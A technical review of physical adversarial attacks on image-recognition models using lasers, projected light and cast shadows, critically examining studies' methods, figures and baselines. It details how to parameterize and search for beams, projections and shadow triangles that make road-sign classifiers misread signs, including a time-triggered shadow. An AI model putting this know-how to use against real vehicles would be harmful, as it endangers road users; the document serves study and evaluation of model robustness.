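# Adversarial attacks on image recognition with lasers, projected light and shadows

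## How added light or shade changes what a camera and a neural network see

Light-based adversarial attacks try to make image-recognition software err by changing the light that falls on an object. The attacker shines a laser, a flashlight or a projected picture on the object, or casts a shadow across it, but never touches it. Most of the founding experiments date from 2018 to 2023. Road signs are the usual target, because a car may fail to stop if its software misses a stop sign.

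The attacks in this literature are more selective than dazzling the camera, which any strong enough lamp will do. A computer program tries different colours, positions, widths or shapes of light until it finds one that makes a particular neural network err. A person looking at the same object can often still recognise it easily.

### Labels, boxes and scores

A classifier is a model that gives one label to a whole picture or to a cut-out of it. It computes a score between 0 and 1 for every possible label and picks the label with the highest score. A detector finds the objects in a scene, puts a labelled box around each and gives each box a confidence score. The user sets a threshold and discards the boxes that score below it. *SLAP* (Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues, 2021), a study of stop signs under projected light, set the threshold at 0.4 for YOLOv3, a fast detector of that period, and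 at 0.6 for the slower Mask R-CNN.

In a hiding attack, the attacker pushes an object's score below the threshold so that the detector doesn't report it. Suppose a stop sign scores 0.45 in ordinary light and a patch of colour lowers that by 0.1, which takes it below the threshold. The sign disappears from the detector's output without being mislabelled. A classifier always ranks some label first, so attacks on classifiers generally aim for a wrong label instead. For both kinds of attack, the attack success rate is the share of test pictures or video frames in which the model makes the error the attacker wants, though studies differ in what they count.

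The classifiers and detectors in these studies learned from a few public collections of labelled pictures. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs of animals, tools, vehicles and much else. LISA (American road signs) and GTSRB (the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark) consist of footage from cameras in cars, in which people have marked the position of each sign. LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN are small sign classifiers trained on these two collections. Lovisotto and colleagues gave them cut-outs of only 32 by 32 pixels, so each pixel covers about two centimetres of a 60-centimetre sign.

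### Why the change has to be large

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gives a wrong output. The taxonomy of attacks from NIST (2025), the US standards institute, files this under evasion, meaning that the attacker leaves the trained model alone and alters only what goes into it. The simplest recipe fits on one line, here in the notation of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*:

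X_adv = X + ε · sign(∇J)

X is the picture and J is the loss, a number that grows as the model does worse on the true label. The gradient ∇J shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises J. Each pixel then moves in that direction by ε steps on a scale of 0 to 255. With ε at 2 or 4, a person will hardly notice the change, but thousands of pixels together raise the loss. Even much stronger random noise causes far fewer errors.

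Kurakin and colleagues then printed such pictures, photographed the sheets with a phone and ran the photographs through Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier of the time. Of the adversarial examples that had worked before printing, 12.5% stopped working with ε at 16 and 61.1% with ε at 2. With a more refined method, which took many small steps towards the label the model scored as least likely, 72.2% stopped working even with ε at 16. Each figure rests on at most 102 pictures, so the percentages are imprecise, but they show fairly clearly that perturbations often fail after being photographed if they depend on exact relations between pixel values.

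A further test on 1,000 pictures, with simulated damage instead of a real camera, helped to locate the cause. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the examples made with the one-line method, while blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80 or 90% of those made with the refined methods. Inception v3 is long out of date, but Han, Deng and Huang (2026) repeat in *VIPA*, a projector study, that subtle perturbations rarely survive real capture, though they didn't measure this again.

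Physical attackers therefore accept that their changes will be visible. The best-known example is the patch, a printed sticker or poster with an optimized pattern that the attacker fixes to the object. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* (2025) explains that digital attacks usually stay within a numerical limit on how much pixel values may change, while physical ones are more conspicuous because they must work under changing light, pose and distance. Attackers who use light also accept being more conspicuous for the same reason, and mostly use bands, blobs and coarse patterns instead of fine speckle.

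### One relation between light, surface and camera

For each colour channel (red, green and blue) a camera records roughly

recorded value = clip[ exposure × reflectance × (ambient light + added light) ]

Ambient light is the light already falling on the object from the sun, the sky or lamps. Reflectance is the fraction of incoming light of a given colour that the surface reflects. Exposure is a single multiplier that combines shutter time, lens opening and sensor gain. Clipping sets every value above 255, the top of the scale, to 255. A real camera also applies a tone curve that brightens dark tones, which changes the numbers below but not which values are brighter than others.

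Two published versions are more elaborate but keep the same basic structure. Gnanasambandam, Sherman and Chan (2021), in *Optical Adversarial Attack*, replace the single reflectance with a three-by-three table for every pixel, because a projector's green light, for example, also registers to some degree in the camera's red channel. They treat the ambient light as a constant offset. *VIPA* adds the projector's blur, the surface's angle and the tone curve.

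If a white part of a sign reflects 90% of every colour, the ambient light is 100 units and the exposure is 2, the camera records 2 × 0.9 × 100 = 180 in each channel. Adding 30 units of white light raises this to 234. Adding 60 units gives 288, which clips to 255. Added light can't bring the pixel below 180, so an attacker with a lamp can't write a black letter on white paint. Writing a white letter on black paint is nearly as hard. For black paint that reflects 4%, the camera records 8, and raising that to 180 would take added light more than twenty times as strong as the ambient light. *Projecting Trouble* (Nichols and Jasper, 2018), an early projector study, listed this among the constraints that digital attacks don't face.

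Added light can darken other parts of the image because most cameras adjust to the scene automatically. A bright spot can make a camera cut its exposure, say from 2 to 1.5, and unlit white paint elsewhere on the sign then falls from 180 to 135 although the light on it hasn't changed. Nichols and Jasper point to a similar shift in colour balance. An attacker with a projector can also light the whole object an even grey first, as Gnanasambandam and colleagues do. The pattern can then make parts of the object darker than that grey, but never darker than they are under ambient light alone.

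A shadow multiplies the ambient light by a number below 1 and adds no light of its own. A card that blocks the sun but not the light from the sky might leave a fifth of the total, which would reduce a white pixel from 180 to 36. If the shade removes every colour equally, the red, green and blue channels all fall by the same factor, so the attacker can choose the shadow's position, outline and depth but has hardly any choice of colour.

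The colour of a surface also limits how far added light can change its appearance, whereas a printed patch can be black or white on any surface. Suppose the red paint of a stop sign reflects 60% of red light and 5% of green and blue. Under the same ambient light, the camera records the paint as 120, 10 and 10 in red, green and blue. A pure blue beam as strong as the ambient light changes this to 120, 10 and 20, which is still red. On the white lettering next to it, the same beam gives 180, 180 and 255, a clear blue tint. Lovisotto and colleagues found this pattern when they shone a range of colours on a real stop sign and recorded shades of red from the red paint and bluer tones from the white.

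Bright or glossy surfaces can also be hard to attack. According to Gnanasambandam and colleagues, a vivid red shirt is a hard target because its red channel is already close to its maximum, and a glossy apple is hard because it reflects the light. They conclude that such an attack could not go unnoticed. Where a surface responds weakly, the attacker has to increase the light until people can see it.

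### How much light is a lot

Lux is a unit for the visible light falling on a surface, equal to one lumen per square metre. Projector makers state total light output in lumens. In an example from Lovisotto and colleagues, a 2,000-lumen projector fills one square metre and so adds 2,000 lux. They expect its picture to look good in an office at about 500 lux but to be barely visible outdoors on a sunny day at about 18,000 lux.

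This follows from the relation above. A camera shortens its exposure as the scene gets brighter, which cancels much of the overall brightness. The picture still shows the ratio of ambient plus added light to ambient light alone. The last column of the table gives this ratio for those 2,000 lux on a surface of any reflectance, before clipping.

| Situation | Ambient light (lux) | Brightening from 2,000 added lux |
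|---|---|---|
| Dim living room | 50 | 41 times |
| Office | 320–500 | 5 to 7 times |
| Tree shade, summer afternoon | 370 | 6.4 times |
| Overcast day, around noon | 1,000–2,000 | 2 to 3 times |
| Upright surface facing away from the sun | 10,700 | 1.2 times |
| Upright surface facing the sun | 47,700 | 1.04 times |

The figures for tree shade and for upright surfaces are medians from *Improving filter recommendations* (Marié, Moger and Brasselet, 2026), a sunglasses study in which people in Paris wore light sensors on the front of their spectacles. They suit road signs better than the usual tables, which often describe light on level ground. They also show how much the light reaching a sign depends on which way it faces. Indoor light varies widely too. *Ambient light level varies with different locations and environmental conditions* reports an indoor median of 190 lux on sunny days and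 98 on cloudy ones, both well below the level in a properly lit office.

Measured success rates of projector attacks fall as ambient light rises. Shadow attacks, by contrast, need direct sunlight, because blocking the sun changes little when most of the light comes from an overcast sky.

### Searching for the right light

In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient, as in the one-line recipe above. An attacker using light controls a lamp rather than the pixels, so the calculation must also include how the light changes each pixel. One more unit of light raises an unclipped pixel by exposure times reflectance, which in the example is 1.8 levels on white paint and 0.1 in the blue channel of red paint. It doesn't raise a clipped pixel at all. An optimizer that takes this into account will mainly adjust the light where it changes the recorded pixels.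 Projector studies therefore often build a projection model, a function that predicts the colour a camera records when a projector throws a given colour on a given surface, and compute the gradient through it.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs. Each picture submitted to the model is called a query. NIST notes that the output may be only a label or may include the model's confidence. The confidence helps the attacker greatly because it shows how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Nichols and Jasper used differential evolution, a search that maintains a population of candidates, makes new ones by combining and modifying the old, and keeps those that do better. Each candidate had five numbers, which gave the position and the red, green and blue values of one small square of light. In their later trials, each search used 200 photographs.

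*VIPA* notes that searches without gradients become less efficient as the number of parameters describing the light grows. A single beam, as in the first laser attack, needs only a handful. Lovisotto and colleagues projected pictures of 25 by 25 coloured cells, which need 1,875 parameters, and they used gradients.

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query the target model may compute the attack on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Kurakin and colleagues demonstrated transfer with their printed pictures, some of which fooled a phone app that ran a different classifier. But *CAPAA* (2025) reports that projector attacks optimized for a single classifier often fail on others.

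### Surviving outside the computer

The early printed examples seem to have worked only within narrow limits. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the print had to sit right in front of the camera, with little variation in light, distance or angle. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) had by then introduced the standard remedy, expectation over transformation. Instead of raising the loss on one picture, the optimizer looks for a single perturbation δ that raises the average loss over many random versions of the scene:

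choose δ to maximize the average of J( t(X + δ) ) over random transformations t

Each transformation t changes the view, size or brightness. Lovisotto and colleagues sampled viewing angles of up to 30 degrees to either side, rotations of up to 5 degrees, signs between 25 and 90 pixels in size and brightness shifts of up to 13 levels out of 255. The method prepares an attack for the sampled conditions, with no guarantee that it will work in others. Thirteen levels is small compared with changes in daylight, and for their indoor tests they computed separate projections for each level of ambient light.

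In a digital test, software draws the light or shadow into a stored picture. This takes little effort and allows thousands of trials, but the software may draw effects that no lamp could produce. For example, adding 100 to the blue value of the red paint above gives 120, 10 and 110, which is purple, whereas a real blue beam as strong as the ambient light raised the blue value only to 20. When Gnanasambandam and colleagues left the optical limits out of their optimization for a cardigan, the computed pattern required colours that their projector could not produce on the wool.

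In a physical test, a camera records real light or shade on a real object, so reflectance, exposure and clipping don't have to be simulated. However, physical tests cover far fewer objects, places and cameras than simulated ones. Both kinds of test need a random-light baseline, which is the error rate when the same kind of light is added without optimization. Nichols and Jasper included this baseline for their toy figures and also tested plain white light, which in many cases was about as effective as the optimized square.

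## A laser beam across the picture

A laser beam has fewer settings than most attacks with light, so it is a good case for asking how much the optimizer adds to the effect of any bright line across a picture. *Adversarial Laser Beam* (Duan, Mao and colleagues, 2021) introduced the attack, which later papers call AdvLB or AdvLaser. The imagined attacker switches on a pocket laser pointer just before a camera takes its picture and leaves nothing on the object afterwards. All the experiments targeted ResNet50, an ImageNet classifier widely used at the time, and the attack was black-box, with access only to the model's confidence scores.

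### The beam as five numbers

In the digital version, software draws the beam as a straight coloured line across a stored picture. A conversion function turns the wavelength λ, between 380 and 750 nanometres, into a red, green and blue colour value C. The angle r and the intercept b place the line at y = tan(r) · x + b. Duan and colleagues capped the width w at 40 pixels, or at most a tenth of the picture. The intensity α stands for the power of the laser, but they kept it at 1.0 while they studied the other settings, and it doesn't appear in their formula for the beam. HEART (2024), a software library for testing models against known attacks, has no intensity parameter for this attack.

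The software adds a layer of coloured light to the picture and clips the sum at 255. How much light a pixel receives depends on its distance d from the line:

d = |tan(r) · x − y + b| / √(1 + tan²(r))

- In the core, where d ≤ w/2, the pixel receives the full colour C.
- In the fading edge, where w/2 < d ≤ 5w, it receives √w · C / d².
- Farther out it receives nothing.

For example, a yellow beam of 580 nanometres has C at 255, 255 and 0. Suppose its angle is 45 degrees, its intercept is 0 and its width is 20 pixels. The pixel at x = 110, y = 100 is 10/√2, or 7.1, pixels from the line, which is inside the core, so it receives all of C. If it shows the red paint of a stop sign at 120, 10 and 10, the sum is 375, 265 and 10, which clips to 255, 255 and 10 and turns the paint yellow. The pixel at x = 120, y = 100 is 14.1 pixels from the line, in the fading edge. Its share of C is √20/200, about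 2.2%, which adds 6 levels to red and green, so the same paint becomes 126, 16 and 10 and is still plainly red.

A beam this wide is a stripe with a hard border, because the printed formula drops from the full colour to 4.5% of it where the core ends. The fading edge matters much more for a very narrow beam. At a nominal width of 1 pixel, the full colour extends 1 pixel to either side of the line and a weaker glow extends 5. In the core of the yellow beam, every red and green value becomes 255, so detail remains only in the blue channel, which helps explain why the model errs.

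### A greedy search with many starts

The search tries to lower the model's confidence in the correct label. It starts with a random beam, picks one of the beam's parameters and a step size at random, and shifts the parameter by that amount. It then runs the model on the picture with the altered beam. If the confidence has not risen, the altered beam replaces the old one. HEART's code tries the shift downwards first and, if that fails, upwards. The search ends when the model's top label is wrong or the search reaches its step limit.

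A search that only accepts improvements easily gets stuck at a beam that no small change improves. Duan and colleagues therefore repeat the search from up to 200 random starting beams. The attack succeeded on 72.8% of pictures with one start, 89.6% with 50, 92.2% with 100 and 95.1% with 200.

In the published pseudocode, the lowest confidence found so far carries over from one start to the next, so a new start accepts a change only if it lowers the confidence below the best result from all earlier starts. If the pseudocode is followed literally, the later starts are mostly random guesses near a random beam. HEART's code instead compares each new start with the undisturbed picture, which gives every start a fair chance to improve step by step. It isn't clear from the paper which version produced the 95.1%.

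To prepare for attacks with real lasers, Duan and colleagues also ran the search on randomly rotated, shifted or noisy copies of a photograph. Nobody can aim a laser pointer at one exact angle and intercept, so they used the copies to find a range of angles that should work. Expectation over transformation has the same purpose, but it would optimize a single beam for the average of all copies.

### The tests in software, in a dark setting and outdoors

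The digital test used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet50 had classified correctly. The attack succeeded on 95.1% of them after 834 queries on average. Any wrong label counted as a success. That is an easy standard to meet on ImageNet, where more than a hundred of the 1,000 labels are dog breeds and a small disturbance can change the model's answer from one breed to another. Duan and colleagues don't report the maximum number of steps per start, or how often 834 random beams per picture would have worked without greedy steps.

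The indoor test used three handheld 5-milliwatt pointers, at 450 (blue), 532 (green) and 680 nanometres (deep red), and three objects, a banana, a conch shell and a stop sign. The researchers photographed each object against a black background with a Google Pixel 4 phone. They drew beams of the pointer's wavelength on the photograph to search for one that would fool the model, then tried to reproduce that beam with the pointer. All attempts succeeded, and the model's three highest-ranked labels were similar for the drawn and real beams, though they differed slightly more for the red beam.

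They don't state how many attempts they made. If they tried every pointer once on every object, the 100% success rate comes from nine photographs, and nine successes out of nine would not be surprising even if the true rate were about 75%. They chose the black background to exclude mislabelling unrelated to the attack. But they report no photographs with a randomly placed real beam, which would have been a more direct check.

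Duan and colleagues also pointed a laser at a stop sign outdoors, using the range of angles from their search, and report a success rate of 77.43%. They don't give the number of photographs, the distance, the ambient light or the error rate without the laser. If the figure is a simple share rounded to two decimals, it came from at least 226 photographs. But many photographs of one sign under similar conditions are not independent trials, so the figure is less precise than it looks. ImageNet also has a label for street signs but none for stop signs. The result shows that a beam can make a general-purpose classifier fail to recognise a street sign, but not that it can make a car's sign reader miss a stop sign. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still limited in dynamic environments, which would include a car approaching a sign.

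The beam is also easy to see. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, 32 people rated how realistic pictures of traffic signs looked, from 1 to 5. Pictures with laser beams drawn on them averaged 2.17, compared with 4.17 for real pictures. Duan and colleagues concede that some printed camouflage is less conspicuous, but argue that the laser is stealthy because it needs to be on only when the camera takes the picture.

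### What a beam does without any search

In what may be their most informative experiment, they drew the same beam, 20 pixels wide at 45 degrees, on 1,000 ImageNet pictures and changed only its colour, without running a search on each picture. The table compares these results with those of the search.

| Beam | Success on ResNet50 |
|---|---|
| Fixed, 380 nm (violet) | 34.0% |
| Fixed, 680 nm (deep red) | 44.1% |
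| Fixed, 480 nm (blue) | 48.0% |
| Fixed, 580 nm (yellow) | 58.9% |
| Search, 1 start | 72.8% |
| Search, 200 starts | 95.1% |

The yellow beam by itself may do less than the raw figures suggest. In those figures, the optimizer adds 36 points to the beam's success rate, and most of the success needs no optimizer. But Duan and colleagues describe the pictures for the fixed beams as "randomly collected", while they say that the model had labelled the pictures for the main test correctly. ResNet50 had an accuracy of 78.19%, so it would mislabel about 22% of random pictures with no beam on them. If the 58.9% includes those errors, the beam caused the mislabelling of about 37% of all the pictures, or 47% of those the model would otherwise have labelled correctly.

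The same doubt applies to the test of width. A violet beam of 400 nanometres succeeded 30.8% of the time when it was 1 pixel wide and 47.7% when it was 40 pixels wide. If Duan and colleagues again used random pictures, the 30.8% is only 9 percentage points above the error rate without a beam, though they call it impressive for such a thin line.

Duan and colleagues chose the fixed beam's angle, intercept and width after many experiments, as values that worked well. A randomly placed beam would probably do worse. In a further test on 100 correctly classified pictures, they varied the angle and intercept and found that beams through the centre of the picture were more likely to succeed. A proper random-light baseline would need the success rate of a single random beam on correctly classified pictures, and that of a random search with the same number of queries as the greedy one. Both figures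 are missing here. The random search would be the fairer comparison, because anyone allowed to try 834 beams on each picture has a good chance of finding one that works.

*Embodied Laser Attack* (Sun, Huang and Wei, 2023) provides a baseline of this kind for traffic signs. The researchers worked mainly in CARLA, a driving simulator, and drew beams only within the sign. Random beams made a classifier err on 10%, 13% and 11% of frames showing speed limits of 30, 60 and 90, and on no frames showing a stop sign. Their method uses reinforcement learning (trial and reward) to train a program to choose the beam's slope, width and wavelength as the car moves. It raised the error rates to 65%, 63% and 52% for the speed limits and 39% for the stop sign. Most of the effect here comes from choosing the beam well, whereas the ImageNet figures suggest the opposite.

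Differences in the pictures, labels and training could explain the reversal. A line across an ImageNet picture can cover both the object and its surroundings, and the attack succeeds if the model picks any of 999 wrong labels, whereas a sign classifier has a few dozen at most. Sun and colleagues had also trained their classifiers until they made no errors on the clean test frames. When they ran the original laser attack against Inception-v3, with the beam likewise restricted to the sign, it succeeded on only 7%, 1%, 15% and 6% of frames for the four signs. This comparison put a method built around queries at a disadvantage, because it allowed no feedback from the model during the attack.

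With feedback, the attack works much better on signs. *Adversarial Wear and Tear* tested it in software on eight sign classifiers and two sets of pictures, one with 14 kinds of sign and one with 10. On ResNet50, it succeeded on 59.1% and 66.0% of pictures, compared with error rates of about 2% without a beam. The averages over all eight models were 70.1% and 59.7%. Three of the models were vision transformers, a newer design that processes a picture as small tiles. They were not clearly safer, with success rates from 41.8% to 76.2% depending on the model and the set of pictures.

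Beams optimized on one classifier transferred poorly to others in the same tests. They made the other seven err on average on 23 to 38% of pictures in the larger set and 12 to 27% in the smaller. Some of those errors would have occurred anyway, because a few of the classifiers mislabelled 13 to 17% of clean pictures. An attacker without access to the target's scores would thus lose more than half of the effect. There seem to be no figures for vision-language models, the most recent kind of model. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) cites the laser beam attack but leaves it out of its comparison.

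### Why the model errs

Duan and colleagues sort the errors roughly into two kinds. In the first, the colour of the beam combines with the object's texture to form a new cue. A king snake under a yellow beam was labelled "corn", whose rows of kernels resemble the snake's scales. A hedgehog under violet light was labelled a cardoon, a thistle-like plant with purple flowers, and a loggerhead turtle under blue light was labelled a jellyfish. In the second kind, the label fits the beam itself, as when the model gave the label "swab" to a picture with a beam across it.

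For the latter kind, they also counted labels before and after adding beams. With beams between 560 and 650 nanometres, the share of pictures with "candle" among the five highest-ranked labels rose from 0.19% to 6.21%. With beams between 470 and 560 nanometres, the share for "spotlight" rose from 0.64% to 7.98%. Maps of the regions that contributed most to a label also showed that a beam in the corner of a picture was enough to shift the model's prediction towards "bubble" or "volcano".

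These increases are large in relative terms, but they account for few of the errors. When only the top label counts, the biggest gain in any colour range was for "tennis ball", which rose from 0.10% to 2.46%. The fixed beams raised the error rate by tens of percentage points, so most of the errors must be spread thinly over many other labels. "Tennis ball" gained most with beams between 470 and 560 nanometres, which are mostly green, and "rapeseed" with beams between 560 and 650, which include yellow. Both look more like matches of colour than of shape, so the two kinds of error overlap.

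A simpler explanation is that the beam covers part of the object. The 20-pixel yellow beam erases the red and green detail in its core and takes up about 7% of the area of a picture 400 pixels across. Yellow fills two of the three colour channels and deep red only one, which may be why yellow did best. Duan and colleagues didn't include a comparison with an opaque grey stripe of the same size and position, which would show how much of the damage comes from the colour and how much from the covering.

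### A line where a pointer leaves a spot

A laser pointer aimed at a sign normally leaves a small bright spot, and its beam can't be seen from the side unless something in the air, such as dust, mist or smoke, scatters some of the light towards the observer. Clean air also scatters a little light, which can be enough to make a strong green or blue laser visible in the dark. In *LaserGuider*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) distinguish between the spot and the visible beam when they compare their work with the laser beam attack. They shone three pointers on real traffic signs and photographed round and rectangular spots. Other attacks that followed the laser beam attack, including *Adversarial Laser Spot* (2022), also used spots, but on unaltered models.

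Duan and colleagues write of shooting the beam onto the object, but they don't mention smoke, mist or a lens that would spread the light into a line. Some of their remarks suit a beam seen in the air. They write that the beam's width in the picture depends on its distance from the camera, and they found the 680-nanometre beam harder to capture. Air molecules scatter blue light of 450 nanometres about five times as strongly as red light of 680. The difficulty with red doesn't settle the question, though, because phone cameras are also less sensitive to such deep red, so a spot on the object would look weak too.

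The formula also fits a beam in the air better than light on a surface. It adds the same colour to every pixel whatever lies behind it, which is right for light that reaches the camera without touching the object. If the light landed on the object, the added colour should depend on how much of it the paint reflects, and red paint could not turn yellow so easily. Duan and colleagues describe the fading edge as the beam losing brightness along its path, following the inverse-square law, but the formula makes the light fade sideways from the line and keeps it constant along the line. A laser beam also spreads so little that the inverse-square law hardly applies over short distances, and they themselves describe it as staying narrow over a long way.

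A laser lights a surface far more brightly as a spot than as a line. A green pointer of 5 milliwatts emits about 3 lumens. *Imperceptible CMOS camera dazzle for adversarial attacks on deep neural networks* (2023) gives a spot size of 3.5 millimetres across for a laser diode of the same power. In a spot that size, 3 lumens produce some 300,000 lux, several times the light on a sign in full sun. A lens could spread the same 3 lumens into a line 60 centimetres long and 3 centimetres wide, roughly the proportions of the 20-pixel beam on a stop sign that fills the picture. The line would add only about 170 lux, less than ordinary office lighting.

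So a 5-milliwatt pointer can't draw the simulated line on a sign by day, but it might in the dark, with a lens or enough haze in the air. Duan and colleagues do recommend their method for studying vision systems in poor light. A beam in the air is also harder to use against a moving car, because the line crosses the sign only when seen from certain positions and shifts across the picture as the car approaches.

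### Training with random beams

As a defence, Duan and colleagues retrained ResNet50, drawing a random beam on each training picture with a probability of 50%. They didn't search for the most damaging beam at every training step, as full adversarial training would, because that could have required too much computation. The attack then succeeded on 77.2% of pictures instead of 95.1%, and needed 2,576 queries on average instead of 834.

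The defence did not appear to reduce accuracy on clean pictures, which rose from 78.19% to 78.40%. Duan and colleagues suggest that training with the beams helped the model generalise better. But on ImageNet's usual 50,000 validation pictures, a gain of 0.21 points is 105 pictures, which is within the range of chance for a single training run.

Retraining remains a weak defence against someone who can query the model freely, since making three times as many queries is easy on a computer. It may help more against light that nobody has optimized, such as glare or a stray reflection. Duan and colleagues could easily have tested this with the fixed yellow beam, but they report no result for it on the retrained model.

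## A shadow cast on a traffic sign

A pocket laser is too weak to draw a line across a sign by day, but anyone can cast a shadow on one with a piece of cardboard. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) computed where a triangular shadow has to fall on a traffic sign to make a classifier misread it. They argue that shadows are stealthier than laser lines or projected patterns because people see them everywhere, though they didn't test this on drivers. They tested the black-box attack, which uses the model's confidence scores, on LISA-CNN and GTSRB-CNN, the small classifiers for American and German signs.

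### A triangle and one number for darkness

In the digital version, a shadow consists of a triangle, given by the coordinates of its three corners, and a number k that sets how dark it is. The software darkens only the part of the triangle that lies on the sign. It first converts the picture from red, green and blue to LAB, a colour system in which L is lightness, A runs from green to red and B from blue to yellow. Inside the shadow, one rule applies to every pixel:

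(L, A, B) becomes (k · L, A, B)

The software then converts the picture back to red, green and blue.

Zhong and colleagues based the rule on 400 photographs from the SBU Shadow dataset, in which the shadows are marked. On average, L in the shadows was 0.43 times its value outside them, while the ratios for A and B were 0.99 and 0.90. The ratio for B is probably lower because blue light from the sky still reaches a shaded surface, giving it a tint that the rule ignores.

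If a camera stores white paint as 180 in each channel, the paint's lightness is about 73 on a scale of 0 to 100 under sRGB, the usual coding of digital pictures. Multiplying by 0.43 gives 31.5, which converts back to 74 in each channel. This corresponds to a physical shadow that leaves about 15% of the light. The stored value falls to 74 rather than 27, which is 15% of 180, because stored pictures include the camera's tone curve.

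The LAB rule is less accurate for coloured paint. A real shadow that leaves 15% of the light in every colour would change stop-sign red from RGB values of 120, 10 and 10 to about 47, 2 and 2. The rule gives 82, 0 and 0, a brighter and purer red, because it keeps the full colour while lowering the lightness. Digital results for signs with a lot of red may therefore differ somewhat from the effect of real shade. All the physical tests used American speed limit signs, which are black on white, so this problem didn't affect them.

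### Finding the three corners

This search moves the shadow's corners to lower the model's confidence in the correct label, as the search for a laser beam does by changing the beam. Zhong and colleagues first tried zeroth-order optimization, which estimates a gradient by changing each number slightly and reading the model's output again. The estimates were often close to zero or enormous. The researchers suspect the pixel grid is the cause, because corner positions are whole numbers and each pixel is either inside the shadow or outside it. A tiny shift of a corner may change no pixels, so the estimated gradient is zero, while a slightly larger shift can darken several pixels along an edge at once and make the model's confidence change abruptly.

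They switched to particle swarm optimization, which needs no gradient. Each particle is one candidate triangle, described by six numbers, and it has a velocity that carries it through the space of possible triangles. In the standard version of the method, each round updates every particle like this:

new velocity = w · old velocity + c₁r₁ · (own best − position) + c₂r₂ · (swarm's best − position)

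new position = position + new velocity

"Own best" is the triangle that gave the lowest confidence this particle has reached so far, and "swarm's best" is the one that gave the lowest confidence any particle has reached. The constants w, c₁ and c₂ set the balance between the three pulls, while r₁ and r₂ are freshly drawn random numbers. The swarm drifts towards triangles that have worked well but keeps exploring around them. The search stops once the model's top label is wrong. If it reaches its limit of rounds first, it starts again from random triangles, up to five times. Allowing more restarts improved the results only slightly.

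### Success on stored pictures

The digital test covered the 16 most common American signs in LISA and all 43 German signs in GTSRB. Zhong and colleagues removed every picture in which the sign's average lightness was below 120, on a scale that evidently runs to 255. Some of these signs were already in shade or near darkness, so another shadow would have changed them little. The success rates therefore apply to well-lit signs. Zhong and colleagues don't report how many pictures they removed, but their percentages for LISA are all consistent with a test set of 733 pictures.

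The second and third columns of the table are conversions of k for white paint, calculated as above. The query counts are averages over successful attacks only.

| k | White paint of 180 becomes | Light left | Success on LISA-CNN | Queries | Success on GTSRB-CNN | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 37 | 4% | 100.00% | 26.6 | 97.37% | 98.3 |
| 0.30 | 53 | 8% | 99.73% | 38.4 | 95.14% | 112.8 |
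| 0.43 | 74 | 15% | 98.23% | 91.2 | 90.47% | 126.8 |
| 0.55 | 95 | 25% | 93.18% | 169.2 | 84.25% | 188.3 |
| 0.70 | 122 | 43% | 72.71% | 293.4 | 66.73% | 343.4 |

The faint shadow, with a k of 0.70, leaves almost half the light and still causes both classifiers to misread most pictures. In daylight measurements from Paris, upright surfaces facing away from the sun received about 22% as much light as those facing it. A card that blocks only the direct sun might leave a similar share, which corresponds to a k of about 0.52. At a k of 0.50, the attack succeeded on 96.04% of the LISA pictures and 87.15% of the GTSRB pictures.

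The classifiers misread no more than 1% of pictures without a shadow, so ordinary errors hardly inflate these rates. The results lack a random baseline, with triangles of the same darkness in random places. Such triangles would probably succeed often when the shadow is dark. With k at 0.20, the search on LISA-CNN needed fewer than 27 queries on average, so many of the successful triangles must have come from the first few rounds, when the swarm is still close to random. The search probably contributes much more for faint shadows, which took hundreds of queries.

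In a separate run, increasing the shadow's corners from three to nine raised the attack's success rate from 97.95% to 99.59% on LISA-CNN and from 90.80% to 97.59% on GTSRB-CNN. Zhong and colleagues still used triangles because complicated outlines look unnatural and are harder to cut and position.

### Cardboard in the sun and a flashlight in a stairwell

For the physical tests, Zhong and colleagues first measured k on site by casting an arbitrary shadow on the sign. They then applied expectation over transformation, using the original picture and ten copies with random variations in sharpness, brightness, perspective, motion blur and k.

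Once the search had found a triangle that made the model misclassify the sign, they ran the swarm again in a second stage to raise the model's confidence in that wrong label. They did this because a car sees a sign in many frames and could take a majority vote, which would defeat an attack whose wrong labels keep changing.

The researchers tested one sign outdoors, an American 25 mph limit, by placing a piece of cardboard between it and the sun. They moved the camera towards the sign while filming, as if from an approaching car. The classifier misread all 220 frames and labelled 211 of them (95.91%) as a 35 mph limit, so a majority vote across the frames would also have returned the wrong limit.

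The indoor test took place in a dark stairwell, lit by a flashlight fixed on the floor above. Zhong and colleagues filmed 100 frames of each of four speed limit signs while walking up the stairs. The classifier misread every frame of the signs for 25, 30 and 45 and 95% of the frames for 35. Depending on the sign, the most frequent wrong label accounted for 71 to 93% of the frames. For the 45 sign, this label was "signal ahead", a warning of traffic lights, and for the others it was a neighbouring speed limit.

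The physical evidence is only five videos, because the frames within each one are not independent trials. Zhong and colleagues report no control video with the sign unshaded or with the cardboard in an arbitrary position, so the effect of optimizing a real shadow is unknown. They also drew the box around the sign by hand in every outdoor frame. A car would have to find the sign itself, and a shadow might make that harder or change where the box falls.

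### A shadow that works at a set time

The shadow of a fixed card shifts as the sun moves. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use this to make a sign unreadable to a classifier at a chosen time, such as the morning rush hour, and leave the sign readable for the rest of the day.

They tested the idea only in simulation. The sign faces south at a latitude of 45 degrees, and the card stands one metre in front of it. The program calculates the sun's height and direction from the date, time and place, then works out where the card has to be for its shadow to form the optimized triangle at 8:30 a.m. It then keeps the card there, draws the shadow for every second from 8:25 to 8:35, and runs the classifier on each picture.

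The attack worked on all eight German speed limit signs tested, for between a few dozen seconds and several minutes. In one example, the classifier identified a limit of 30 correctly until 8:28:07, then classified it as 80 for two minutes and as 20 for another 46 seconds before identifying it correctly again.

These times are plausible. Around the equinox, the shadow in this set-up would move sideways by about 1.7 centimetres a minute, which is a little less than the width of one pixel in the classifier's small input image.

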